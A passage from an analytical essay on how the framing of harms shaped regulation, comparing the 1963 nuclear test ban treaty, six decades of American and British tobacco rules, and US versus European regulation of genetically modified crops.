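| Soviet Union, 1963 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet Union, 1964–1990 | 0 | 494 | 494 | 18.3 |

The United States and the Soviet Union both tested more often after the 1963 treaty than before it, but the comparison depends on the years chosen. The earlier periods include the moratorium and, for the United States, several years in the 1940s with few or no tests. Between 1951 and 1958, when the United States tested every year, it averaged 23.5 tests a year, almost exactly its rate after 1963. Both countries also tested much less in 1964 than in 1962. The Soviet figures include explosions for civil engineering and other peaceful purposes. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, counts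 116 of these. If all of them took place after 1963, Soviet weapons tests fell slightly after the treaty, to about 14 a year. The treaty did little to slow testing, but it is not clear that it sped testing up, as critics sometimes imply.

Underground tests gave weapons designers most of what they needed. In a typical test, engineers lowered a bomb and a rack of instruments down a drilled shaft. Cables carried the readings to the surface in the instant before the explosion destroyed the equipment. Crews could later drill into the cavity, bring up melted rock and calculate the bomb's explosive power from the radioactive products in the rock. Designers could then tell whether a smaller or lighter warhead worked. They could also put electronics and other warheads in a tunnel to see how they withstood a burst of radiation. They mainly lost the ability to study explosions in the open, such as how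 a blast at high altitude disrupts radio and radar.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* reports that the overwhelming majority of nuclear tests served to develop weapons or study their effects. Some of the American underground tests after 1963 involved weapons fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In the same years, the United States developed missiles that could each send up to sixteen accurate warheads to separate targets. Boyer quotes the arms-control specialist Bernard Feld, who in 1975 called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

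### Seven inspections or three

The main alternative to the fallout explanation is that the governments wanted a total ban but could not agree on how to verify compliance. In its official account, the US National Archives attributes the eight years of negotiation partly to "complex technical problems of verification". Seismographs could detect an underground explosion, but scientists could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites, while Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would be spies. By 1963 the Americans were insisting on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. Randall Forsberg, who later wrote the founding statement of the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, wondered why they had not compromised on five.

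Governments could detect open-air tests without inspectors because the debris crossed borders. Rival governments had secretly tracked this debris since the early years of the cold war to learn about one another's weapons. The fallout that frightened the public therefore also made tests easy to detect. A treaty designed only to stop contamination would have banned much the same tests as one designed only to be verifiable, so it is hard to say which concern determined the scope of the partial ban.

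The treaty's rule about debris slightly favors the fallout frame over the inspection dispute as an explanation, because it bans an underground explosion of any size that contaminates another country. The inspection dispute also doesn't explain why the treaty permits very large underground explosions, which foreign seismographs would almost certainly have detected. Negotiators could have banned those and kept arguing about the small ones, and the two superpowers did agree on a size limit eleven years later. The treaty more likely permits large explosions because both governments wanted to keep testing. The United States had already conducted 57 of its 96 tests in 1962 underground, so it would lose little by giving up atmospheric testing. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests by then and had more to lose, although its scientists were developing the technique.

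Fallout does not explain the treaty's timing well. Strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk in 1959, but the treaty came four years later, after the heaviest year of testing ever. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group, says that talks accelerated only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Higuchi's account, however, suggests that concern about fallout never went away inside government. Some leaders and scientific advisers found fallout morally objectionable even while they approved tests for national security. Public distrust had also already led the American and British governments to seek a ban limited to the atmosphere.

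The fallout frame probably mattered most after talks on a total ban had failed. A government worried only about the arms race would have had little reason to sign a treaty that let the race continue. But the public also wanted milk free of fallout, which made a ban on open-air tests worth having for its own sake, and negotiators could agree on it without settling the number of inspections. The frame explains why governments agreed to a partial ban instead of none, but not why they failed to agree on a total ban, which the inspection dispute and the military value of testing explain better.

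Fallout was a real harm, and people might have demanded the same treaty without any campaign. But the framing left out part of the harm. The people who lived nearest the test sites had suffered most, and Higuchi finds that the politics of fallout failed to draw public attention to them. The treaty also left them in some danger, because underground tests sometimes vented radioactive gas and dust, which the treaty permitted as long as the debris stayed inside the testing country.

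### Public concern after the treaty

Boyer's article is the best-known account of what happened to the campaign next. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 16 per cent did, and the issue soon vanished from the list. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded in spring 1964 when only 25 turned up.

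Boyer does not think the danger had shrunk enough to justify the decline in public concern. The first reason he gives for the decline is a perception that the risk had diminished, to which the test ban and later treaties contributed by giving an appearance of progress. Newspapers and the public had greeted the 1963 treaty as the start of a process that would eventually remove the nuclear threat. The threat also became less immediate because open-air tests no longer dominated the news, and underground explosions in Nevada gave television nothing to show and did not make parents worry about fallout in milk. The treaty could therefore have reduced concern both by seeming to solve the problem and by making continued testing less visible.

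He also lists causes that had little to do with the treaty. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, and the pleasant image of the "peaceful atom" displaced the frightening one. A small group of experts took over nuclear strategy. Their theory of deterrence held that each side's ability to destroy the other would stop both from attacking, which made large arsenals seem almost reassuring. The Vietnam War also drew the attention of activists and the public. By 1969 SANE had dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name, and in a poll that year that asked for the country's two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent nuclear war.

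Vietnam cannot explain all of the decline, because some of it came before the major American escalation of February 1965. The Student Peace Union had collapsed almost a year earlier, and in January 1964 Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that public attention had turned elsewhere. He attributed this to the easing of the conflict over Cuba, the treaty, and signs of better relations with Moscow. All three had appeared within about a year, so their timing does not show how much each contributed. The polls help even less, because Boyer gives no figure between 1959 and 1965 and the question was about war, not testing. The movement had also been in trouble before the treaty. SANE expelled communists in 1960 after a senator accused it of harbouring them, several of its directors resigned, and its student branch broke away.

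In 1962, students at the University of Wisconsin formed a group to oppose nuclear testing and the arms race. In the autumn of 1963, just after the treaty, they dropped the nuclear issue and held a rally against American involvement in Vietnam. The treaty may have freed them to turn to Vietnam, though the war might have drawn them away even without a treaty.

There is good evidence that the partial ban of 1963 helped to end public demand for further measures, but weak evidence of how much it contributed. Many people may never have demanded more. Parents who joined the campaign because of strontium in milk got what they wanted, and it would be wrong to say that a symbolic gesture had fooled them. The activists who wanted to end the arms race lost, because they had relied on those parents for numbers.

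Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* dates the revival of the demand to the late 1970s, when the Vietnam War was over and the cold war had worsened again. It adds that contamination from nuclear power plants had renewed the old fears. This time the largest American campaign called for a freeze on the arms race itself, rather than only an end to fallout.

### From the 150-kiloton limit to a comprehensive ban

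Governments also kept negotiating while the public was paying little attention. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Under President Reagan the treaty was still stuck in the Senate over concerns about Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes. Contamination played little part in the debate. The treaty limited weapons development, though generously, by banning the large underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed.

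Verification gradually became easier. From 1976, an international group of scientists spent twenty years designing a seismic network that could detect underground tests anywhere in the world. The end of the cold war removed much of the military reason for testing, and Russia suspended its tests in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Formal negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, and ended in August 1996 without consensus. Supporters then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

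The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. It has 187 signatories but is still not in force, because every state on a named list must ratify it first. Eight of those states, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and in 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council acknowledged that a test explosion would do so (Arms Control Association, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*, 2026). Only North Korea has openly tested a weapon this century, most recently in 2017. Even this treaty does not prohibit countries from building weapons, and American laboratories maintain theirs with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

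In the autumn of 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. He had addressed the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and some people took it to refer to missiles (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Experts warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and catch up on the knowledge it had gained from its earlier tests (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). Russia also threatened to resume testing. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief was still warning that a test by one power could set off tests by others (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

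The current argument is again about cheating. IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, wrote in September 2026 that all the signatories were complying with the treaty. The American government says that China secretly carried out a test in June 2020, which China denies. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) says it was a "decoupled" test, in which a country explodes a device inside a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches foreign seismographs. On 30 September 2026 the agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect such tests. The comprehensive treaty would let its members order an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but it is not yet in force.

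## Tobacco, 1964–2026: warnings, smoke-free places and product limits

Cigarettes have changed little since 1964. Most now have filters and yield less tar in machine tests, but they still burn tobacco, addict people and kill many regular users. Over the same period, Americans have described smoking as a personal risk, a harm to bystanders, a corporate fraud and an addiction that begins in childhood. Legislators turned to different instruments as the description changed. This makes tobacco a better case for studying framing than nuclear testing, where complaints about fallout dominated. However, evidence about smoking also grew over these decades, and the number of smokers fell.

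### Smoking as an informed choice

In January 1964, when about 42 per cent of American adults smoked, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Officials mostly treated the problem as a lack of information that adults needed to decide for themselves whether to smoke, although they could have treated the cigarette as a defective product.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, wanted packs and advertisements to mention death and cancer. Congress replaced this plan with a milder one in the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From January 1966, packs had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act also barred states from adding their own warnings to packs and, for several years, barred the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements.

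The warning label had little visible effect. According to US Department of Agriculture figures, the average adult smoked 4,259 cigarettes in 1965 and 4,280 in 1967. The average then fell to 3,985 by 1970, but in those years stations that ran cigarette advertisements also had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, under a 1967 ruling by regulators. The tobacco companies offered to stop advertising on air, and Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 2 January 1971. Most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared too, and by 1973 the average was back up to 4,148. National totals can't isolate the effect of advertising, but there is no sign in them that the ban reduced smoking in its first years.

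The weak warning requirement also helped the companies in court by making it harder for smokers to get compensation. The companies' lawyers argued that a smoker who had read the pack had accepted the risk, and for decades smokers who sued almost never collected damages. In 1992 the Supreme Court held in *Cipollone v. Liggett* that federal labelling law blocked some claims that the companies should have given stronger warnings.

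### Smoke as a harm to bystanders

The industry's best objection to further rules was that adults who know a risk may be entitled to take it. Campaigners for non-smokers could accept this and still demand a law, because someone breathing a colleague's smoke had not chosen the risk. In 1971, Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a ban on smoking in confined public places. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota passed a broader law in 1975 that confined smokers to designated areas.

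These laws came before good evidence that other people's smoke caused serious disease. In 1981 the epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study of 91,540 non-smoking Japanese wives, which found more lung cancer among those whose husbands smoked heavily. The Surgeon General did not conclude until 1986 that second-hand smoke caused disease in healthy non-smokers. The early laws are some of the best evidence in this history that framing affects regulation, because legislators acted on an argument about rights and nuisance before anyone had measured most of the harm.

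The later evidence seems to have made the rules stricter. Early laws mostly separated smokers from non-smokers in the same building, while later ones tended to ban indoor smoking altogether. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988, California banned it in most indoor workplaces from 1995 and in bars from 1998, and Ireland banned it in nearly all enclosed workplaces in 2004.

In 1978 the Roper polling organisation told the Tobacco Institute, the tobacco industry's lobby group, that people might regard the harm a smoker did to himself as his own business, but not the harm he did to others. Roper considered the non-smokers' movement the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced.

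The bystander argument was about harm from shared air, so it led to smoke-free laws, which are use bans limited to particular places. Smokers could largely meet the complaint by stepping outside, much as governments largely met the complaint about fallout by testing underground. Banning cigarettes or changing their contents would also have restricted people who smoked alone. Legislators could not have justified that by pointing to bystanders, and would have had to answer the free-choice objection again.

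In a 2002 review of 26 studies in the *BMJ*, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz found that completely smoke-free workplaces cut the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points, and that those who continued smoked 3.1 fewer cigarettes a day. The evidence on heart attacks is less consistent. Researchers found a 17 per cent fall in hospital admissions for acute heart conditions after Scotland's smoking ban, but only a 2.4 per cent fall in admissions for heart attacks after England's, and a large American study in 2011 found no short-term fall.

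Smoke-free laws probably made later tobacco rules easier to pass, because they reduced the number of smokers and made smoking less normal. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963, by contrast, had helped end public demand for further measures.

### The industry as a deceiver

In 1994 leaked internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson showed that its executives had privately recognised nicotine as addictive three decades earlier. The same year Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and other states followed. The lawsuits avoided the defence that smokers had freely chosen to smoke in a new way, because the plaintiff was a state seeking to recover its own spending.

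In November 1998, 46 states and the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. They also gave up most outdoor advertising, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, shut down the Tobacco Institute, and paid for a foundation to campaign against youth smoking. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion.

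The settlement combined compensation with limits on marketing, which suited the complaint that companies had lied. A company that stopped misleading people could go on selling the same cigarette. Companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, which would be expected to reduce smoking. Smoking among school students fell from 25.3 to 18 per cent between 1999 and 2002, and Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005), writing in the *American Journal of Public Health*, attributed about 22 per cent of that decline to the foundation's "truth" advertising campaign. The settlement also gave states a financial interest in the companies' survival, since the annual payments states receive depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell.

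The fraud frame was compatible with regulating the product itself. An earlier draft settlement, announced in June 1997, would have given the FDA power over nicotine, but it needed an act of Congress. A Senate bill based on it failed in June 1998 after the companies spent about $40 million on advertisements that attacked it largely as a tax increase. The states then agreed to a settlement that did not need an act of Congress.

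### Children, addiction and the 2009 Act

The objection that smoking is a free choice is weak if smokers start as children and then can't stop. *Coalition comments on nicotine standard proposed rule* (2025) traces official recognition of nicotine as the addictive drug in tobacco to the Surgeon General's 1988 report. In the mid-1990s, FDA Commissioner David Kessler combined the concerns about addiction and early smoking by calling smoking a "pediatric disease". Legislators later appealed similarly to child safety when they wrote rules for chatbots.

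Age limits followed most directly from this account. A 1992 federal law pressed every state to ban sales to people under 18, and Congress raised the national minimum to 21 in December 2019. Needham, Massachusetts, had raised its own minimum to 21 in 2005. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13 to 7 per cent in Needham and from 15 to 12 per cent in 16 nearby communities. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence comes from only one town.

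Kessler's FDA also tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. Its 1996 rule restricted sales and advertising to minors but set no limits on the cigarette itself. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2000 by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes came under the drug law, which requires approval before sale, the FDA would have to remove them from the market because it could not find them safe, and that Congress had plainly meant them to stay legal.

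Congress addressed this problem with a separate law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 22 June 2009. According to the FDA, the Act gave the agency authority over the manufacture, marketing and distribution of tobacco products. The agency can set product standards, which are rules on what a cigarette contains or emits, if they are "appropriate for the protection of the public health". When it does, it must consider the whole population, including people who might start smoking or be less likely to quit.

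The Act does not let the FDA ban all cigarettes or any other whole category of smoked tobacco, or require a product's nicotine to be zero, according to *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?*, a Food and Drug Law Institute article by a former policy director of the agency's tobacco centre. New tobacco products generally need the FDA's permission before sale, but those already on the market in February 2007 do not. Familiar cigarettes therefore escaped a requirement that applies to newer and sometimes less harmful products.

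Congress banned fruit, sweet and spice flavours in cigarettes from September 2009 because they appealed to children, but it exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues (2017) estimated in the *American Journal of Preventive Medicine* that the ban cut the probability that an adolescent smoked cigarettes by 17 per cent. But adolescents used more menthol cigarettes, cigars and pipe tobacco, which offset part of the gain.

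The Act also required graphic warnings on packs, but courts have blocked them for more than a decade. One appeals court struck down the first set in 2012 as a violation of free speech. In August 2026 another upheld a delay to the second set because the FDA had probably exceeded its narrow power to adjust the warnings, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. American constitutional law can make disclosure harder to impose than a ban on smoking in bars, even though disclosure ranks lowest on the grid's scale of force.

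### The proposed limit on nicotine

On 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office, FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) proposed limiting nicotine to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco. The limit would cover cigarettes, rolling tobacco, pipe tobacco and most cigars, but not e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches, hookah tobacco or premium cigars, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule* reports. Companies would have to make the whole cut within two years of the final rule.

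The FDA's proposed nicotine limit would restrict what a cigarette can do to its user. The agency proposed it half a century after Minnesota restricted where people could smoke. The limit follows closely from the framing of smoking as an addiction. Cancer comes mostly from other chemicals in the smoke, which a low-nicotine cigarette still produces, so the limit would save lives only by making it easier for people to quit and harder for teenagers to become addicted.

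Trials support the first part of that reasoning. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Reducing Nicotine in Cigarettes Will Reduce Addiction and Save Lives* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of cigarettes with 0.4 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, about 95 per cent less than ordinary cigarettes. Smokers who received them smoked less, had weaker cravings, and were twice as likely to report trying to quit in the following month. Researchers can't ethically give cigarettes to teenagers who don't smoke, so the case for prevention relies on indirect evidence. The FDA projected that the rule would lead 12.9 million smokers to quit within a year, keep 48 million young people from starting and save 4.3 million lives by the end of the century. These modelled figures depend heavily on how many people would turn to illegal cigarettes.

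Manufacturers argue that a nicotine limit of 0.70 milligrams is zero in practice and therefore illegal. One of them, ITG Brands, said the change would take at least eight to twelve years. Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco centre in President Trump's first term, told Bloomberg Government that the rule was lawful and matched what that administration had wanted (*Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*, 2025).

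In 1994, long before the proposal, the addiction researchers Neal Benowitz and Jack Henningfield suggested a gradual cut in nicotine. The FDA began work on a limit in 2018 but dropped it from its agenda in 2019, after the commissioner who had championed it left (Fortune, 2019). The Biden administration revived it in 2022.

The limit is now dormant, with no legal force and no announced date for a final rule. In September 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, listed it under "completed actions", a heading that also covers work an agency has abandoned. But the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids still called it a proposed rule in April 2026, and the FDA had it on its public list of tobacco rules that summer.

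### Sales bans by year of birth

The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco, cigarette papers or herbal products for smoking to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they are, as the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) explains. Adults may not buy these products for them either. Local officials can fine or prosecute retailers. The rule does not cover vapes, which shops may still sell to adults.

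The government's announcement, *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026), presents the law as a way to protect children and break the cycle of addiction. But the law will still apply to those children at 30 or 60, so over several decades it becomes a product ban. Its effect on smoking is still unknown.

New Zealand passed a similar law first, in 2022, under a Labour government. It used the same birth date and also required less nicotine in tobacco and far fewer shops selling it. A new coalition led by the National Party repealed these measures in February 2024, before any took effect (Bangkok Post, *New Zealand repeals landmark anti smoking law*). Labour promised in August 2026 to restore the generational ban (Health Coalition Aotearoa, *Election 2026*, 2026), but the final election results on 27 November gave Labour and its allies 58 of 130 seats. *The final 2026 election results are in,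 but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026) found that they could not form a government even with the seven members of the centrist Opportunity party. A generational ban in New Zealand therefore looks unlikely soon.

A change of frame does not easily explain the repeal. Both sides still said they wanted fewer people to smoke. The Public Health Communication Centre records that National's health spokesman had backed the nicotine cut in 2022, although most of the party's members of parliament opposed the law. National's coalition agreement with two smaller parties included the repeal. *Thank you for smoking* (Canty and Hefler, 2023) reports that the incoming finance minister admitted tobacco tax revenue would help pay for promised tax cuts.

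### Industry power and existing smokers

There is also strong evidence from American history that industry power kept governments from regulating the product itself. In 1974 a senator and a public health association asked the new Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban high-tar cigarettes. The commission replied that it had no such power, but a court disagreed. Congress then passed a law in 1976 that removed tobacco from the commission's authority. It had already exempted tobacco from the 1970 law on controlled drugs, and in 1976 it also left tobacco out of a new law on toxic substances. Campaigners had thought of a product rule decades before the nicotine proposal, and legislators deliberately prevented it.

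The proposed menthol ban shows the industry's current methods. The FDA received 175,000 comments on its 2022 proposal, and researchers at Rutgers University found that 97 per cent were form letters against the ban. Nearly half of the letters matched the wording of campaigns by the cigarette companies Altria or Reynolds American, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). The Biden administration delayed the ban, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. The letters may not have been decisive, because the White House also feared an election-year backlash, particularly among Black smokers, most of whom use menthol. FDLI's article notes that a Reynolds subsidiary gave $8.5 million to the main fundraising group supporting Trump's 2024 campaign, though it doesn't claim that the money bought the withdrawal.

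Industry influence and the free-choice frame often support each other. *Adult smokers deserve legal choices. The FDA is blocking them* (Burr, December 2026) argues that slow FDA reviews deny adults less harmful alternatives to cigarettes. Richard Burr is a former senator from North Carolina, the largest tobacco-growing state. The FDA had already relaxed its policy that spring, with guidance that allows some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches to be sold while their applications are pending. Child-health advocates are challenging the guidance in *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint* (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026) because these are the tobacco products young people use most.

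The number of smokers also mattered. A ban in 1965 would have taken a legal and addictive product from about 50 million Americans, many of them voters. Burr cites an FDA estimate that more than 30 million still smoke. But smokers are now a much smaller share of adults, and the nicotine limit has still stalled, so their numbers alone can't explain the delay.

Neither explanation fits the early smoke-free laws well. The companies fought those too, at a time when more than a third of American adults smoked, and they often lost. They probably lost because of the argument that smoking harms bystanders, although smoke-free laws also had advantages that a product rule lacked. Smokers could keep their cigarettes, and campaigners could start with city councils, where the industry had less influence than in Congress. The companies later persuaded many state legislatures to forbid stricter local rules.

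The British law shows that a government can also defeat the industry over the product itself. Parliament acted when only about one adult in ten smoked, and it chose a birth date that lets everyone who can already buy cigarettes legally keep doing so. The oldest people covered turn 18 on the day the ban begins.

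## Genetic modification, 1973–2026: regulating the process or the product

In the 1990s, American and European officials reviewed some of the same genetically modified (GM) plants from the same companies. The Americans treated them mostly as ordinary crops with a new trait, while the Europeans treated them as a new kind of organism. Comparing the two avoids one problem with the history of tobacco, in which the evidence of harm grew while the descriptions changed. Rules on laboratory research predated both systems, and scientists had requested those rules before the research had hurt anyone.

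### Escape from the laboratory

In 1973 researchers in California spliced together DNA from different organisms and had bacteria copy the result, a technique called recombinant DNA. Most laboratories used *Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium, and some scientists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and spread. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most, which would have given bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, or inserted DNA from animal viruses. Researchers appear to have complied.

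About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume genetic modification experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed rooms and filtered air, and often bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting dealt almost entirely with the risk of modified organisms escaping from the laboratory.

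The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. It set four levels of physical containment and banned a few kinds of experiment, as well as the release of altered organisms into the environment. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their funding. On the grid of point and force, these were development controls, ranging from standards to bans.

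The NIH guidelines controlled research before it had produced victims, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers who would bear the burden had proposed the controls themselves, most of them depended on one funder, and hardly any companies had products to defend. The guidelines did not bind private firms, and Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend them but passed none. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in the late 1970s, as experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria posed little danger. These findings did not weaken the objection to redesigning living things, which the guidelines had never addressed.

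Framing the harm as escape also worked badly once researchers wanted to release organisms on purpose. In 1983 the NIH approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because the agency had not properly studied the environmental effects. By then companies were working on crops, and the argument shifted to farming and food.

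### One maize in two systems

In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which created no new law. It divided biotechnology products among agencies that already regulated similar ones. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would handle risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides, and the FDA food. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes the framework's central principle as regulating products according to their characteristics and risks, not the process that made them.

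The European Community's Directive 90/220, adopted in 1990, regulated the process instead. Anyone who altered an organism with one of the listed techniques had to get it assessed and authorised before releasing or selling it. The stated reason was that the effects of release could be irreversible, according to *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* (Skogstad, 2011). The EU again faced the choice between regulating a technology and regulating its products with its AI Act, which has separate rules for large models and risky uses.

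A maize called Bt-11, now owned by the Swiss company Syngenta, went through both systems. It contains a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, which makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars. In the United States, the maize fell into three existing regulatory categories. The USDA reviewed it as a possible plant pest because its makers had used a fragment of DNA from a plant virus. The EPA treated the protein as a pesticide. The FDA did not require approval but held a voluntary consultation on whether the maize was as safe to eat as any other. All three agencies had finished by the end of 1996, and nobody had to label the food as genetically modified.

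Europe allowed imports of Bt-11 grain in 1998, but an application to sell Bt-11 sweetcorn as food stalled for years. The European Commission approved it in May 2004, using a default procedure because national governments could not agree, as Seifert recounts in *The Transatlantic Conflict over Biotechnology and the Hegemony of Physical Risk*. The approval covered eating the sweetcorn but not growing it, and shops had to label it.

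Product-based regulation was sometimes strict. Organic farmers spray Bt on their crops, and they feared that insects would become resistant if millions of acres of maize produced the same toxin. In 1998, after a campaign and a lawsuit, the EPA required growers of Bt crops to take steps to delay resistance. It had no such rule for Bt sprays, as Ely, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) note in *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany*. The campaigners succeeded because a pesticide regulator could act on their complaint. If they had complained about corporate control of seed, they would have had no obvious agency to turn to.

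### Product, process and programme

The best-known account of why countries differed is *Product, process, or programme* (1995), a chapter by Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard University. It distinguishes three national cultures of regulation. American officials looked at products and counted only physical risks to health or the environment. British officials looked at the process of modification and also considered wider social risks. The Germans, who remembered the bitter conflicts over nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, treated biotechnology as a programme, meaning a relationship between technology and society that could also go wrong politically. A parliamentary commission reported on the opportunities and risks of genetic engineering in 1987, a court in Hesse ruled that industrial use needed its own legislation, and Germany's Genetic Engineering Act followed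 in 1990.

The order of events in Germany supports the view that these ways of seeing the problem came before the rules, because parliament debated the social meaning of the technology for years before it legislated. Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares the law on abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and GM crops, and finds similar national differences in each. American courts treated abortion as a matter of personal liberty, British law left much of it to doctors, and in Germany the constitutional status of the embryo was central. The British abortion law dates from 1967 and the main American ruling from 1973, so rules about crops cannot have produced the pattern.

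That is decent evidence of lasting national habits, but weaker evidence that a particular frame produced a particular rule. Jasanoff infers the cultures partly from laws, then uses them to explain other laws. A lasting habit also can't easily explain a change. Using legal documents and 57 interviews, Ely and colleagues found that British policy became much more open to public and ethical argument after the food scandals of the 1990s. They also found that it moved towards looser rules for gene editing after Brexit. They explain this by changes in who could take part in the debate.

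Jasanoff herself points out that when governments and companies promoted biotechnology, they called it revolutionary, with its own methods and its own kind of patents, but when the subject was regulation, they called it one more small step in the history of plant breeding. This suggests that promoters chose the frame to suit the rule they wanted. They had strong official support in the United States, where, Seifert reports, the government had already identified biotechnology as essential to American competitiveness. The American half of the comparison therefore provides little evidence of whether the frame itself influenced regulation.

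The European case is more informative because officials there changed their minds. In the early 1980s the European Commission largely accepted the view of industry and many scientists that modified organisms needed no special law. Skogstad describes how Green parties and environmental groups then found allies in the Community's institutions. A 1987 European Parliament report referred to "special risks associated with genetic engineering methods", and a proposal to ban the sale of some products for five years failed by one vote. The 1990 directive incorporated the claim that the process was new and risky.

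Even so, other circumstances helped the new frame shape the law. Denmark and Germany had started to write their own laws, which threatened the single market and made some common European rule necessary. The Commission's environment department was responsible for the draft, and the biotechnology industry was too poorly organised to resist much. The threat to the single market explains why Europe needed a law, but a common law on the American model would have addressed it equally well. The choice of the process as the trigger for regulation owes more to the frame and to its supporters being in positions to shape the law.

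### The halt on approvals

By the mid-1990s Europe was moving towards the American position. The Commission wanted faster approvals, and a 1997 regulation let companies skip a full risk assessment for a GM food that was "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, though they had to label it. But in March 1996, in an unrelated scandal, the British government admitted that people could probably catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, from beef, which officials had denied for years. A month later the Commission approved imports of a GM soya, and early in 1997 it approved a GM maize against the wishes of member states.

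In both cases the Commission relied on scientific advisers who had found no risk, as the British government had over beef. Consumer and environmental groups made the comparison, and shoppers found it persuasive. Unlabelled American soya was arriving in the same months. Retailers afraid of losing customers removed food that might contain it and arranged GM-free supplies from overseas. Austria, Italy, Luxembourg and France banned products the Community had approved. The EU authorised no new GM organisms after October 1998, and in June 1999 ministers announced they would approve none until the directive was reformed.

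BSE changed the rules for GM food even though it provided no evidence about soya or maize, so the harm itself can't explain the change. The elixir deaths of 1937, by contrast, involved an untested drug and led to rules on untested drugs. After BSE, people had lost trust in food regulators, and campaigners presented GM food as the regulators' next mistake. Both can explain the change, but they are hard to separate. The campaigners' story would probably have failed without the distrust, and without the story, people might have directed their distrust at pesticides or anything else in the shops.

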